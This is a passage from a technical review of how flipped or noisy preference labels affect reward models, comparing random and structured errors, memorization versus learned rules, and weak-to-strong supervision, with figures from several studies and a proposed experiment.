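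With clean labels, the largest gain grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each tenfold increase in data added a little less than the one before. With a third of the labels wrong, the gain followed the same formula somewhat less closely. For the smallest reward model, the formula explained 95% of the variation in gains, compared with 99% for clean labels. Aouad and colleagues suggest that more comparisons are needed before the errors average out. They also prove that the same growth rate is achievable under Bradley-Terry noise of any fixed strength, although stronger noise lowers the guaranteed gain.

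### A change to every rating that does almost nothing

Some datasets record both which response a rater prefers and how strongly. HelpSteer2 uses seven levels, from −3 (the first response is much worse) through 0 (a tie) to +3 (much better). In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) corrupted these ratings in two ways and trained reward models based on Llama-3.1-8B on the corrupted data. The first method, which they call systematic shift noise, moves a rating one level up or down with equal probability. The second replaces the rating with a random draw from all seven levels.

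The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench. Its last column follows from the design, in which a random draw has the opposite sign to a rater's true preference three times in seven.

| Ratings corrupted | Accuracy, one-level shift | Accuracy, random replacement | Preferences reversed by random replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 84.3% | 0% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% | 11% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% | 21% |
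| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% | 32% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% | 43% |

Accuracy fell as more ratings were randomly replaced, and with every rating replaced the model was close to guessing. (In the last row, 43% of preferences reverse, another 43% keep their direction by luck and 14% become ties, so nothing remains to learn.) The shift had no clear effect even when it changed every rating. The pattern was the same on the second benchmark, RM-Bench, where accuracy was 65.4% with clean ratings, 64.7% with all of them shifted and 45.2% with all of them replaced.

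A one-level shift never flips a preference, so this result is not evidence that structured flips are harmless. The shift can turn "slightly better" into a tie or into "better", but never into "slightly worse". The only ratings that gain a false direction are true ties, which randomly become slight preferences for one response or the other. The comparison is therefore between a flip rate of zero and flip rates of up to 43%.

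The name "systematic" is also misleading. Afsharrad and colleagues use it to describe raters who consistently overstate or understate their preferences, but in their experiment the direction of each shift is random. Upward and downward shifts then cancel on average, except at the ends of the scale, where a 3 can only stay or become a 2. The training method can adjust for what remains, because it learns cut-offs for how large a score gap each rating requires and can move them when the ratings become less precise. As more of the training ratings were shifted, the models fitted the shifted ratings worse, but their performance on clean validation data stayed about the same, which suggests that they didn't fit the individual shifts.

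By contrast, a shift that always moved ratings toward the longer response would turn ties into preferences for the longer response, and slight preferences for the shorter response into ties. Afsharrad and colleagues didn't test this kind of shift.

Small differences in the table are weak evidence. The model trained with every rating shifted scored higher than the one trained on clean ratings. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, it scored 88.1%, compared with 72.6% for the model trained with three quarters of the ratings shifted. Shifting more ratings is unlikely to improve reasoning, so results probably vary by several points between training runs.

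### Flips that depend on what the rater sees

The widest comparison of structured and random flips used simulated robots. Li and colleagues built noise types, including some described earlier as flips on close calls, that put the same number of flips in quite different places. In their main tests, a two-legged walker, a running "half cheetah" and a four-legged robot each had to learn to move. A program compared pairs of short movements by their true reward, and the researchers then flipped 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of its labels. The walker and the cheetah learned from 1,000 comparisons and the four-legged robot from 4,000.

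The training method was RIME, which includes a denoiser. RIME compares each label with the current reward model's prediction, keeps labels that roughly agree with it, and reverses labels that strongly contradict it. It was designed for random flips.

The table shows results at a flip rate of 40%. Each figure is the average true reward per attempt (maximum 1,000) over five training runs, followed by the standard deviation between runs.

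| Noise type | Pairs whose labels flip | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Any pair, with equal probability | 120 ± 104 | 309 ± 102 | 102 ± 25 |
| Distance | Similar movements | 360 ± 166 | 270 ± 161 | 89 ± 53 |
| VAE | Movements that a neural network encodes similarly | 94 ± 90 | 212 ± 107 | 130 ± 45 |
| Magnitude | Movements with very different joint torques | 271 ± 221 | 114 ± 68 | 107 ± 56 |
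| Margin | Pairs the current reward model scores closest | 113 ± 125 | 2 ± 5 | 120 ± 93 |
| Distance hybrid | A mix of distance and margin | 170 ± 170 | 0.04 ± 0.08 | 91 ± 46 |
| VAE hybrid | A mix of VAE and margin | 84 ± 34 | 251 ± 150 | 120 ± 56 |
| Magnitude hybrid | A mix of magnitude and margin | 90 ± 64 | 79 ± 73 | 58 ± 33 |
| Adversarial | Pairs where the wrong label best fits the current reward model | 217 ± 112 | 26 ± 36 | 79 ± 42 |

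Structured flips can do much more or much less damage than random ones. In HalfCheetah, the robot's average reward was 0.04 under distance-hybrid noise, meaning it learned nothing, compared with 309 under uniform noise at the same rate. In Walker, the reward was 360 under distance noise, three times the 120 under uniform noise. The ranking also varies by task, with distance-hybrid noise the most damaging of all in HalfCheetah but slightly less damaging than uniform noise in Walker.

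Results vary widely between runs. In several cells of the table, the standard deviation is as large as the average. On a robot-arm task called Sweep Into, uniform noise gave a higher average at 30% (1,718 ± 2,078) than at 20% (1,331). With five runs per cell, the collapse in HalfCheetah is far too large to be chance, and the Walker result probably is too. Most of the smaller differences could easily be chance.

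The hybrids may also look more damaging than they are. Li and colleagues tried several mixing weights for the magnitude hybrid and reported a different "optimum" for each task and flip rate. If "optimum" means the most damaging weight, the comparison with uniform noise is biased against the hybrid, because uniform noise had no such tuning.

Margin noise did severe damage on some tasks because it flips every label in the group of pairs that the current reward model scores closest. The flip rate within that group is therefore 100%, far above the threshold of one half. Early in training, these pairs may include a good movement and a bad one that the reward model hasn't yet learned to distinguish, so the flips affect the comparisons from which it has most to learn. RIME can't easily find these flips, because the reward model has no confident prediction for the wrong label to contradict.

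### How much of the damage comes from the denoiser?

Li and colleagues repeated the experiments with PEBBLE, a method that has no denoiser, and both of the extreme differences at 40% flips disappeared. In HalfCheetah, distance-hybrid noise gave 280 and uniform noise gave 234. In Walker, distance noise gave 94 and uniform noise gave 127. The extreme differences therefore depended on the combination of the flips and the denoiser.

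The pattern extends to the three tasks not in the table, in which a robot arm presses a button, swings a hammer or sweeps an object into a hole. In the averages Li and colleagues report for all six tasks and four flip rates, RIME did worse with structured noise than with uniform noise in 114 of 156 comparisons (73%), while PEBBLE did worse in only 70 of 168 (42%). These comparisons aren't independent, since all the noise types in one task and at one rate are compared with the same uniform result, and the two totals cover slightly different noise types. Still, they give no sign that structured flips are generally worse when the training method does nothing to remove them.

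RIME limited the harm from random flips well, at least on the robot-arm tasks. With 10% uniform noise, it raised the average reward from 2,216 to 3,806 on the button-pressing task and from 2,478 to 4,058 on the hammer task. Structured flips may therefore do more damage in a cleaned dataset largely because cleaning removes fewer of them.

The magnitude hybrid is an exception. Even with PEBBLE, which has no denoiser, it did more damage than uniform noise in 11 of the 12 combinations of movement task and flip rate.

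### The rater that was wrong 46% of the time

In another experiment, Li and colleagues replaced the artificial flips with real rating mistakes by Qwen2.5-VL, a model that takes both images and text. The task was CartPole, in which a cart must keep a pole upright. The researchers showed the model pairs of images, asked which pole was closer to vertical, and dropped pairs on which it gave no preference.

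The smallest version, with 7 billion parameters, mislabeled 45.8% of the remaining pairs, yet the agent that learned from its labels scored −201, where 0 is perfect. When the same share of labels was flipped at random, the agent scored −2,237 and failed completely.

A rate of 45.8% multiplies the number of comparisons needed by about 140 under the formula for random flips, so the failure isn't surprising. The rater's own mistakes were much less harmful because most fell on nearly identical images, such as one pole leaning slightly left and another leaning slightly right by almost the same angle. A rater who guessed on the 92% of pairs where the two images were almost the same, and was always right on the other 8%, would be wrong 46% of the time. That rater would still give the correct label whenever the difference was large.

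Each flip on a near-identical pair also has little effect, because a flip changes a training step roughly in proportion to how much the two options' features differ. A flip between a vertical pole and a fallen one changes the step much more.

This advantage didn't hold for the larger versions of the rater. The 32-billion-parameter version was wrong on 7% of pairs, and its mistakes led to a score of −158, while random flips at the same rate led to −22. The 72-billion-parameter version was wrong on 0.8%, and the scores were −46 for its mistakes and −23 for random flips. Li and colleagues did only one training run for each of these, so the differences may be chance.

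The rater didn't do well when its errors fell on clear cases, either. In a second task, a robot arm had to push a ball into a goal. Many mistakes were again on similar images, but in one example the ball was already in the goal and the rater judged it out of view. The smallest version of the rater was again wrong 46% of the time, and no version produced an agent that solved the task. Random flips at the same rates didn't either, so the task may have been too hard for this method.

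### When close calls matter

Wu found that errors on close calls do serious damage in language data, although they seem to do little in CartPole. In one condition, Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of HH-RLHF pairs with the smallest score gaps, and in another, the 30% with the largest. Reversing the closest pairs nearly destroyed what both reward models learned, while reversing the clearest pairs left most of it intact. The smaller model's preferences reversed on 40% of pairs in the first condition and 23% in the second. Flipping half of all labels at random reversed 44%.

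Two differences from CartPole help explain this. First, the CartPole rater was roughly guessing on near-identical pairs, so its errors partly canceled, whereas Wu reversed every label in the chosen group. Second, even responses with a small score gap may differ in many ways that roughly balance, or in one important way that the model hasn't learned. Reversing the label then has a large effect on the features that differ, as margin noise does in the robot tasks.

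Counting reversals also overstates the importance of changes on close calls. A small change in scores is enough to reverse a close preference, and little true reward may depend on it. But this doesn't explain why the average score gap also collapsed.

Reversing the clearest pairs did little damage, which is harder to explain. Under the standard loss, a flipped label on a clear pair should push hardest against what the model has learned. Wu suggests that close pairs supply most of the learning signal. That would explain why correct labels matter on close pairs, but not why wrong labels on clear pairs seem to matter less. The finding comes from two models and one dataset, and it needs repeating on data where the true gap between responses is known independently of a reward model's score.

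The question matters in practice because real errors probably concentrate on close calls. Wu asked 50 people to choose between AI responses, then secretly presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. The participants failed to notice the swap in 91% of 200 trials, and many went on to justify the choice they hadn't made. When AI judges were told that they had preferred the other response, they were more likely to accept this if their original preference was weak.

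### What predicts the damage

The flip rate on each kind of pair is a better guide to damage than the overall rate, as the one-half threshold implies. Gao and colleagues added noise that kept the flip rate below one half on every pair, and training still helped when the average rate was 45%. Margin noise reversed every label on the pairs it affected, so the flip rate on those pairs was 100%.

The damage from a reversed preference depends on the true difference in quality between the two responses. Suppose a reward model learns the wrong preference on one fifth of prompts and always picks the worse of two responses there. If the better response is worth 0.2 points more, the average loss over all prompts is 0.04 points. If it is worth 3 points more, the average loss is 0.6 points, fifteen times as much at the same flip rate. The reward model's own scores may not reflect the true difference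 in quality.

Whether the errors cancel depends on their direction, but none of these experiments deliberately made flips favor one feature of the responses. The nearest case is magnitude noise, which reverses labels when two movements differ greatly in torque. If running faster takes more torque, most of these flips will favor the weaker movement, and the robot will learn to move less forcefully. This may be why magnitude noise did much worse than uniform noise in HalfCheetah at 40%, with either training method, although Li and colleagues didn't check. On the robot-arm tasks, where they measured the movement of the arm's tip instead of torque, magnitude noise was often milder than uniform noise. With RIME and a flip rate of 40%, the reward for pressing the button was 2,907 under magnitude noise and 1,238 under uniform noise.

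## Which flips do models memorize, and which do they learn as a rule?

A reward model can fit a flipped label in two ways. It can memorize the pair through details that occur nowhere else, such as an unusual name in the prompt, without changing how it scores other pairs. Or it can learn a rule from something many flipped pairs share, such as the longer response winning, and apply that rule to pairs outside the training data. Memorization does limited harm because the policy will rarely get those exact prompts again, but a rule can affect any response the reward model scores.

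### How to measure each one

Fit to wrong training labels is the share of flipped training pairs on which the model prefers the response the flipped label marks as better. A high share shows that the model has absorbed the labels, but not whether it memorized them or learned a rule. Held-out repetition is the share of wrong labels that the model reproduces on pairs held out of training. It rises if the errors follow a pattern that carries over to new pairs.

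Held-out repetition needs a baseline in preference data because a label has only two possible values, so every mistake a reward model makes on a flipped pair reproduces the wrong label. A model that is right on 70% of new pairs will match about 30% of the random flips among them without having learned anything from flips. The useful figure is how much more often the model repeats flipped labels than a model trained on clean labels does. Classifiers with thousands of categories barely have this problem, because their mistakes rarely match the wrong label by chance.

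Another method gives both measurements for each label but takes more compute. Researchers train many models on random subsets of the data and record how often the models reproduce a label when its example is in the training set, and how often when it isn't. If models reproduce a wrong label 90% of the time after training on it and 10% of the time otherwise, they have memorized it. If the figures are 90% and 85%, the models make the same error without that example, most likely because they learned it from other examples. If the figures are 10% and 5%, the models haven't learned the label at all. The usual memorization score is the difference between the two figures. It is 80 points for the memorized label but 5 points in both other cases, so it doesn't distinguish a learned rule from a label that had no effect.

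### Why models usually fit isolated errors last

*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) proves that a small network learns in two stages when some labels flip at random. The network sorts examples into two classes. Each example contains a signal shared by its whole class and random detail unique to that example. The flip rate is below one half in both classes.

At first, all the examples affect the network's weights about equally. Correct labels strengthen the signal and flipped labels weaken it, but the signal grows overall because more labels are correct. Each random detail is reinforced by only one example, so it has less influence at this point. By the end of the first stage, the network assigns every training example to its true class, including those with flipped labels.

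From then on, the flipped examples drive most of the weight updates, because only their labels still contradict the network's predictions. These updates increase the weights on the random details of each flipped example. For a fixed share of the flipped examples, those details eventually outweigh the signal, and the network reproduces the wrong label.

Experiments in the same work showed this pattern. In a simulation with 100 examples and a 10% flip rate, the network's fit to the flipped labels fell to zero and then climbed. An image classifier trained to tell airplanes from automobiles with 20% of labels flipped did the same, and eventually fit all the wrong labels. Its early predictions relied on wings and car outlines, and its later ones on background clutter. Its accuracy on new images stayed below that of the same network trained without flips.

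Even if a network fits isolated flips through their unique details, memorizing them can cause mistakes on new examples that resemble the flipped ones. The theorem predicts a lasting test error of at least half the lower of the two classes' flip rates, based on the assumption that test examples reuse random detail from the training set. In preference data, such mistakes could happen when a user sends a prompt very close to one with a flipped label.

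Models don't always learn correct labels before wrong ones, either. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained small networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, with some of the training answers replaced by random wrong ones. Early in training, the networks fit the wrong answers slightly faster than the correct ones, as did a small network that classified handwritten digits. Liu and Lu attribute this to computing each training step from the whole dataset, which can let a wrong label influence the step more than a correct one. Developers usually train language models on small batches, so the same effect may not occur there. But *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports something similar for language models that earn a reward by matching a reference answer. On mathematics problems, a Llama model's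 training reward rose almost as fast with heavily corrupted answers as with clean ones.

Liu and Lu also found that memorization can hide a correct rule. With 80% of the training answers wrong, the networks did badly on new sums. When the researchers kept only the strongest repeating pattern in each neuron's weights, accuracy on new sums became nearly perfect. The networks had learned to add, but the random errors they had memorized were interfering with their answers. A model that fits wrong labels closely may therefore still have learned the rule behind the correct ones.

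### What changes when the wrong labels share a feature

The two-stage theorem covers only random flips. A calculation shows what happens to its argument when the flipped pairs share a feature. The reward model in this example adds up weighted features, and the data has 10,000 pairs in which one response is clearly better. In 2,000 of these pairs, the worse response contains a bulleted list and raters mark it as the winner. No other response contains a list.

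At the start of training, each pair pushes with a strength of one half. The 8,000 correct labels push the weight on quality up by 4,000 and the 2,000 flipped labels push it down by 1,000, for a net push of 3,000. The weight on lists gets a push of 1,000, and the weight on a detail found in only one flipped pair gets a push of one half. The model therefore learns about quality first, and its early predictions contradict the flipped labels, as they would with random flips. But the weight on lists grows 2,000 times as fast as the weight on any unique detail, and it overtakes the weight on quality once the correctly labeled pairs stop pushing. The model then fits all 2,000 wrong labels, and it will also prefer a worse response with a list in pairs it has never seen.

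In this example the model fits the wrong labels late but still learns them as a rule, so late fitting doesn't prove memorization. With 4,000 such pairs instead of 2,000, the push on lists would be 2,000 and the push on quality 1,000. The model would then fit their wrong labels from the first step rather than late in training.

In real data, directional flips affect only some of the pairs with the feature. If raters flip 40% of the labels that should favor the shorter response, length explains why longer responses win so often, but not which labels were flipped. A model can learn a general bonus for length, but it then has to memorize the pairs whose labels the bonus doesn't predict. Some of these memorized labels are correct, because the shorter response was good enough to win anyway.

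### Human errors in image labels

The first large comparison of this kind used photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid online workers to relabel its 50,000 training images. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10N, has three human labels per image. About 18% of individual labels are wrong, and taking the majority label for each image lowers the error rate to 9%.

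For comparison, they made artificial errors that matched the human rate of confusion between each pair of classes. If people labeled a certain share of trucks as automobiles, the artificial version relabeled the same share, chosen at random. Both versions are structured, since a truck is more likely than a frog to be labeled an automobile, but only the human errors also depend on the individual image.

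Networks memorized the human errors more readily than the artificial ones. Wei and colleagues counted a training image as memorized when the network gave some class a probability above 95%. This measures only confidence on training images, so it can't distinguish rote memorization from a learned rule. Accuracy on new, correctly labeled images is more informative. With standard training, it was 4 to 6 percentage points lower after human errors than after artificial ones when 9% to 18% of labels were wrong, and 9 points lower when 40% were. Something about the human errors carried over to new images. On a harder dataset with 100 classes, the gap was only 1.2 points.

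Lim, Larson and Leach (2024), in *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise*, looked for the cause by training 1,500 networks on CIFAR-10N, each without a random part of the labels under study. More of the artificial errors than of the human ones had low memorization scores, which seemed to contradict Wei and colleagues. The score compares how often networks reproduce a label when they have trained on it and when they haven't. Many artificial errors scored low because the networks didn't reproduce them even after training on them. Human errors more often scored low because the networks reproduced them in both cases, so these errors were learned without being memorized. Lim and colleagues show this difference in a scatter plot but don't give the share of errors in each group.

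The human errors that networks learned this way came in clusters of similar pictures. One cluster contained deer that people had labeled as horses, though some look more like moose. Lim and colleagues then created artificial errors of the same type by giving every image in a tight cluster a wrong label. At an error rate of 35%, every training method they tried was 4.5 to 9 points less accurate with clustered errors than with errors concentrated on borderline images. At the higher rate they tested, the difference was 14 to 30 points.

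### Held-out repetition in product listings

*AlleNoise* (Rączkowska, Osowska-Kurczab and colleagues, 2024) directly measured how often models trained on text repeat label errors on held-out examples. The dataset has 502,310 product titles in 5,692 categories from Allegro, an online marketplace. About 15% of the products were in the wrong category, and staff or customers had identified the right one. The researchers also added four kinds of artificial error to the correct labels at the same 15% rate.

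| Errors in 15% of labels | Wrong labels repeated on held-out titles | Test accuracy, standard training |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 74.9% |
| Any other category, at random | Near zero | 72.0% |
| Always the next category in the list | Near zero | 71.9% |
| A neighboring category, such as winter for summer tires | 2–8% | 71.8% |
| A category the classifier tends to confuse with the right one | 2–8% | 70.8% |
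| Real listing errors | Up to 70% | 63.7% |

(The repetition figures are ranges over several training methods.)

The classifier hardly ever repeated errors that always pointed to the next category, even though they were perfectly regular. The local flip rate was only 15% in every category, so the true category remained the best guess. The real errors were spread unevenly. Most safety shoes, for example, may be listed under derby shoes or ankle boots. In many categories more than half of the products had the wrong label, so the classifier's best guess there was the error. It repeated structured errors on new titles mainly where they outnumbered the correct labels, as the one-half threshold implies.

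One objection is that some titles are hard to place, so a classifier trained on perfect labels might make the same mistakes as people. The errors based on the classifier's own confusions partly test this, because they used the categories it was most likely to choose by mistake, and repetition still stayed at 8% or below. The researchers' choice of products may also have raised the figure. They took the correctly labeled products from the most popular items and the mislabeled ones from complaints and clean-ups, so a classifier could use signs that a product is obscure to predict a wrong label.

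### What happens in reward models

The best-known report of memorization in reward models is in Cohere's *Command A* (2025), a paper on how the company built a language model for businesses. It says that Cohere's reward models memorized heavily and suffered a "catastrophic collapse" when trained on the same data a second time. Cohere therefore trained them in two stages, first with a single pass over about 4 million lower-quality samples that several reward models had relabeled, then on about 350,000 high-quality samples. The paper gives no figures for the collapse and doesn't say whether flipped labels contributed. Memorizing correct labels through incidental details could also make a model worse on new pairs.

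Others have trained for longer without a collapse. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) reports that accuracy on held-out pairs didn't fall significantly even after five passes. Besides running simulations, Luo and colleagues trained a language model with DPO on real responses with flipped labels, and a second pass helped at every flip rate. They measured win rates against a model trained for two passes on clean labels. The second pass raised the win rate from 38% to 50% with clean labels, and from 26% to 35% at the highest flip rate. The gain may have been smaller because the model memorized some flips, but it was clearly still learning something useful. Differences in model size and training method may explain why Cohere saw a collapse and the others didn't.

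Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) come closest to testing this directly in *What do Reward Models Memorize?* They used PRISM and a second dataset in which people chose the best of four responses. For each dataset, they trained 25 reward models of about a billion parameters, leaving out different raters each time, so that each pair was used to train 20 models and held out from the other 5. Accuracy on new pairs was only slightly lower after three passes over the data than after one, falling from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on the other dataset. The training loss dropped sharply at the start of each new pass, a sign that the models recognized pairs they had seen before.

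The models learned several simple rules and memorized the exceptions. On new pairs, they favored longer and more complex responses. When a brief response, sometimes a single word, had won, they usually predicted this only if they had trained on that pair. They also preferred responses that complied with the request, and had to memorize the cases in which a refusal won. In PRISM, where 21 language models wrote the responses, they learned which of the 21 tend to win and memorized the pairs in which a weaker one won. Pairs on divisive political topics followed neither pattern. Predictions for these were middling whether or not the pairs were in the training data. Raters sincerely disagree about such topics, so there may be no single preference to learn.

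Nobody knows which labels in these datasets are wrong, so these results don't show whether the models memorized flips or learned them as a rule, but they do show that memorization is a poor sign of error. If raters mistakenly favor long answers, their flips support the rule that longer is better, and the memorized exceptions include correct labels that favor shorter answers. A developer who filtered out memorized pairs as suspicious would then remove evidence against the bias.

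Verhoeven and colleagues also found that the models memorized the pairs on which raters had the strongest preferences rather than the close calls. These labels are probably the least likely to be flips. On PRISM, the training objective set larger target score gaps for these pairs, which may have caused the effect, but the effect also appeared in the other dataset without that objective. The estimates for individual pairs are rough because only five models scored each pair without having trained on it.

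### What researchers infer from classifiers

Several common claims about reward models rest on evidence from classifiers. The claim that reward models learn from correct labels first and fit random flips later rests mainly on image classifiers and the theorem about a small network. The claim that they repeat human errors on new pairs, while random flips leave little trace, comes from CIFAR-10N and the product listings. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, for example, cite work on supervised learning to argue that a reward model is likely to absorb the shared bias of stressed raters. The theory of directional flips makes their claim plausible, and the rules that Verhoeven and colleagues found show that reward models generalize from simple features, but neither shows that a reward model learned a rule from wrong labels.

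Reward models might behave differently from image classifiers. A classifier can give any image any label, but a reward model gives each response one score, which limits what it can memorize. If A is labeled better than B, B better than C, and C better than A, no three scores can match all three labels, however large the model is. Random flips create such cycles when raters compare the same responses repeatedly. In datasets where each response appears in only one pair, a large model can fit every flip.

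### An experiment that would settle the question

Experiments on reward models have so far only partly shown which flips models memorize and which they learn as a rule. Wu compared random flips with flips on the closest and clearest pairs at the same rate, but didn't report how well the models fit the flipped labels. Afsharrad and colleagues trained models for five passes on two kinds of corrupted ratings and tested them only on clean data. Verhoeven and colleagues measured predictions with and without training on each pair, but their data had no known flips.

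To settle the question, researchers could start with pairs whose correct labels are known and add a trigger feature unrelated to quality, such as a fixed closing sentence. They would add it to the better response in 20% of pairs and to the worse response in another 20%. In the structured condition, they would flip labels only where the worse response has the trigger. Flipping 40% of those labels gives an overall flip rate of 8%, and flipping 80% gives 16%. In the random condition, they would flip 8% or 16% of all labels, chosen at random. A third condition would put the same number of flips on close calls, and a fourth would have no flips. Each response should appear in only one pair, so that preference cycles don't stop the model from fitting a flip.

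The researchers would then test each model on its flipped training pairs, on new pairs where the worse response has the trigger, and on new pairs without the trigger.

| What the model did with the flips | Fit to flipped training labels | Mistakes on new pairs with the trigger | Mistakes on new pairs without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Didn't learn them | Low | Same as with clean labels | Same as with clean labels |
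| Memorized them by rote | High | Same as with clean labels | Same as with clean labels |
| Learned them as a rule | High | Many more | Same as with clean labels |
| Learned less in general | Low or high | Somewhat more | Somewhat more |

At the 8% flip rate, fewer than half of the affected pairs are flipped, so a flexible model should still choose the better response on new pairs of this kind, but by a smaller score gap. The researchers would therefore need to record the gaps as well as the choices. At 16%, more than half are flipped, and the model should choose the worse response.

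Repeating the tests during the first pass and after each later one would show whether reward models fit the correct labels first. It would also help explain Cohere's collapse. If flipped labels cause the collapse, accuracy on a second pass should fall further with random flips than with clean labels. If accuracy falls just as far with clean labels, memorizing correct labels is enough to cause it.

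## How does model capacity change what is learned?

Whether a flip behaves as random or structured depends partly on the model. Suppose one response is clearly better in each of 10,000 preference pairs, but raters pick the worse one whenever the prompt relies on an outdated fact about tax law. If 2,000 pairs have such prompts, the flip rate is 20%.

A small reward model may be able to tell which response is better but have no feature for whether a tax rule is outdated. It then can't distinguish the 2,000 prompts with flipped labels from the rest, so the flips affect it as random ones would. It fits the labels best by predicting an 80% chance that the better response wins on every pair, a score gap of 1.39, and so ranks the better response first on all 10,000 pairs. A larger model that can recognize outdated tax rules can match every label, which means ranking the worse response first on the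 2,000 flipped pairs.

If a developer tests both models on new pairs labeled by the same raters, the larger model will match 100% of the labels and the smaller one 80%. But the larger model will match the true preferences on 80% of the pairs, and the smaller one on 100%.

But the damage doesn't rise steadily with capacity. Suppose a medium-sized model has a rough feature for tax questions, which is active on 1,600 of the 2,000 affected prompts and on 800 of the other 8,000. Two thirds of the labels on those 2,400 prompts are flipped, so the model learns the wrong preference on all of them. That is 24% of all pairs, more than either of the other models gets wrong. If the feature were weaker, and active on 1,200 affected prompts and 1,600 others, only 43% of the labels on those prompts would be flipped, and the model would choose correctly everywhere. Low capacity isn't always safe either,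 as the earlier example of a model with a single preference about length showed.

Extra capacity also lets a model memorize random flips. But larger models usually have better pretrained features, which make the correct preference easier to learn. A comparison between model sizes measures all these effects combined.

### Random flips at different model sizes

The table compares models of different sizes from Shen and colleagues' experiment with random flips. It shows the percentage of its own peak accuracy that each model kept at a flip rate of 30%.

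| Starting model | Parameters | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | LMSYS | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-350m | 350 million | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| TinyLlama-1B | 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama2-7B | 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama2-7B-chat | 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

Among the three models without chat training, the share of accuracy kept did not rise or fall steadily with size. The largest model kept the smallest share on every dataset, as expected if larger models memorize more flips, but the 1-billion-parameter model kept a larger share than the 350-million-parameter one on every dataset.

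The two Llama2 models have the same number of parameters, but the chat version did almost 14 percentage points better on HH-RLHF. Meta had already trained it on part of that dataset, so it may have started with much of what a model learns from the correct labels, which training on the flipped labels would have had to undo. This can't explain the whole difference, because the chat version also did about 6 points better on SafeRLHF. On LMSYS it did 2 points worse. The three models without chat training also differ in more than size, because they come from different model families with different pretraining data.

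Measuring each model against its own peak also complicates the comparison, because a more accurate model can lose a larger share of its peak before reaching chance. If the 350-million-parameter model peaked at 60% on HH-RLHF and Llama2-7B at 70%, keeping 88.6% and 78.9% of those figures would leave them at about 53% and 55%. Both would have lost roughly 70% of their advantage over guessing, and the larger model would still be slightly more accurate. The table doesn't report how well the models fit the flipped labels or how much results vary between runs, so it can't show that memorization caused the larger drop.

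### Learning from a weaker model's labels

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) varies the capacity of the model being trained while keeping a realistic source of label errors. It trains a small model from the GPT-4 family on correct labels, uses it to label new examples, and then trains a larger model on those labels. The small model stands in for human raters who supervise a system more capable than they are, and its errors are structured because they depend on the limits of its ability.

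They measured success by the share of the possible improvement that the student achieved:

share recovered = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy of the same student trained on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 70%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that copied the supervisor, errors included, would also score 60% and recover none of the gap.

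On 22 language tasks, the share of the gap that students recovered grew with their size and was often above 50% for the largest students. On chess puzzles, it shrank as students grew. On the comparisons OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, so better pretraining helped least on preference data.

Larger students also repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller students, even though they had more capacity to fit them. This seems to contradict the tax example, in which the larger model learned the raters' error. The results may differ because some errors are easier for a student to represent. A small model's mistakes come from its own crude features, and a larger model may have no simple feature that predicts them. It may well have one for a mistake that people make, since it learned from so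 much human writing. Burns and colleagues make the same point about their analogy when they say that future models may imitate human errors more easily than their students imitated a small model's.

### Which errors the student inherits

To test this explanation, Burns and colleagues built supervisors whose errors a student could reproduce exactly. They trained linear classifiers on the internal features that a mid-sized model computes for science questions. Each supervisor used only some of the features, while its student could use them all. The students barely improved on their supervisors and repeated many of their errors. When random flips replaced the supervisors' errors at the same rate, the students became much more accurate than their labels.

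They then added random flips to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features. The student's accuracy came close to what the supervisor's had been before the flips. The student had averaged out the random errors in these labels but kept the structured ones.

Experiments with fine-tuned language models had similar results. At the same overall error rate, results varied widely depending on where the errors fell. Students quickly fit errors on the longest prompts, but with random flips their accuracy often kept improving throughout training. Some of this difference comes from the local flip rate, because every label on the longest prompts was wrong.

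In the most extreme test, the researchers ended every prompt with a sentence stating the supervisor's answer and asking what the student thought, so the student could copy the supervisor just by reading that sentence. The average share recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%. A modified loss that rewards the student for confident disagreement had recovered about 80% on the original tasks, but less than 5% here. Pretrained knowledge did little to prevent copying once a simple feature predicted the label perfectly.

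Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact formula for this kind of inheritance. Their student is a linear model on fixed features, trained with squared error and unlimited data. Any supervisor's error splits into a part that the student's features can represent and a part that they can't. The student copies the representable part in full and filters out the rest, so

student's error = error it would make with correct labels + representable part of the supervisor's error

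In their example, the supervisor's average squared error is 5, the sum of a component of size 4 and one of size 1. The student would have an error of 2 even with correct labels. If its features can represent only the smaller component, its error is 2 + 1 = 3, which is lower than the supervisor's 5. If they can represent only the larger one, its error is 2 + 4 = 6, which is higher. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds the same pattern in another analysis of linear regression, where the student copies its teacher's error in full in the directions it learns and suppresses it in the others.

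The formula defines precisely how structure depends on the model, but it applies to regression with a linear student. A reward model whose features change during training could learn to represent an error that it would filter out at first. Li and Cai's experiments are also synthetic. In one, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors spread evenly in all directions and 0.34 when they were structured. Nobody has measured how often real label sources differ this much.

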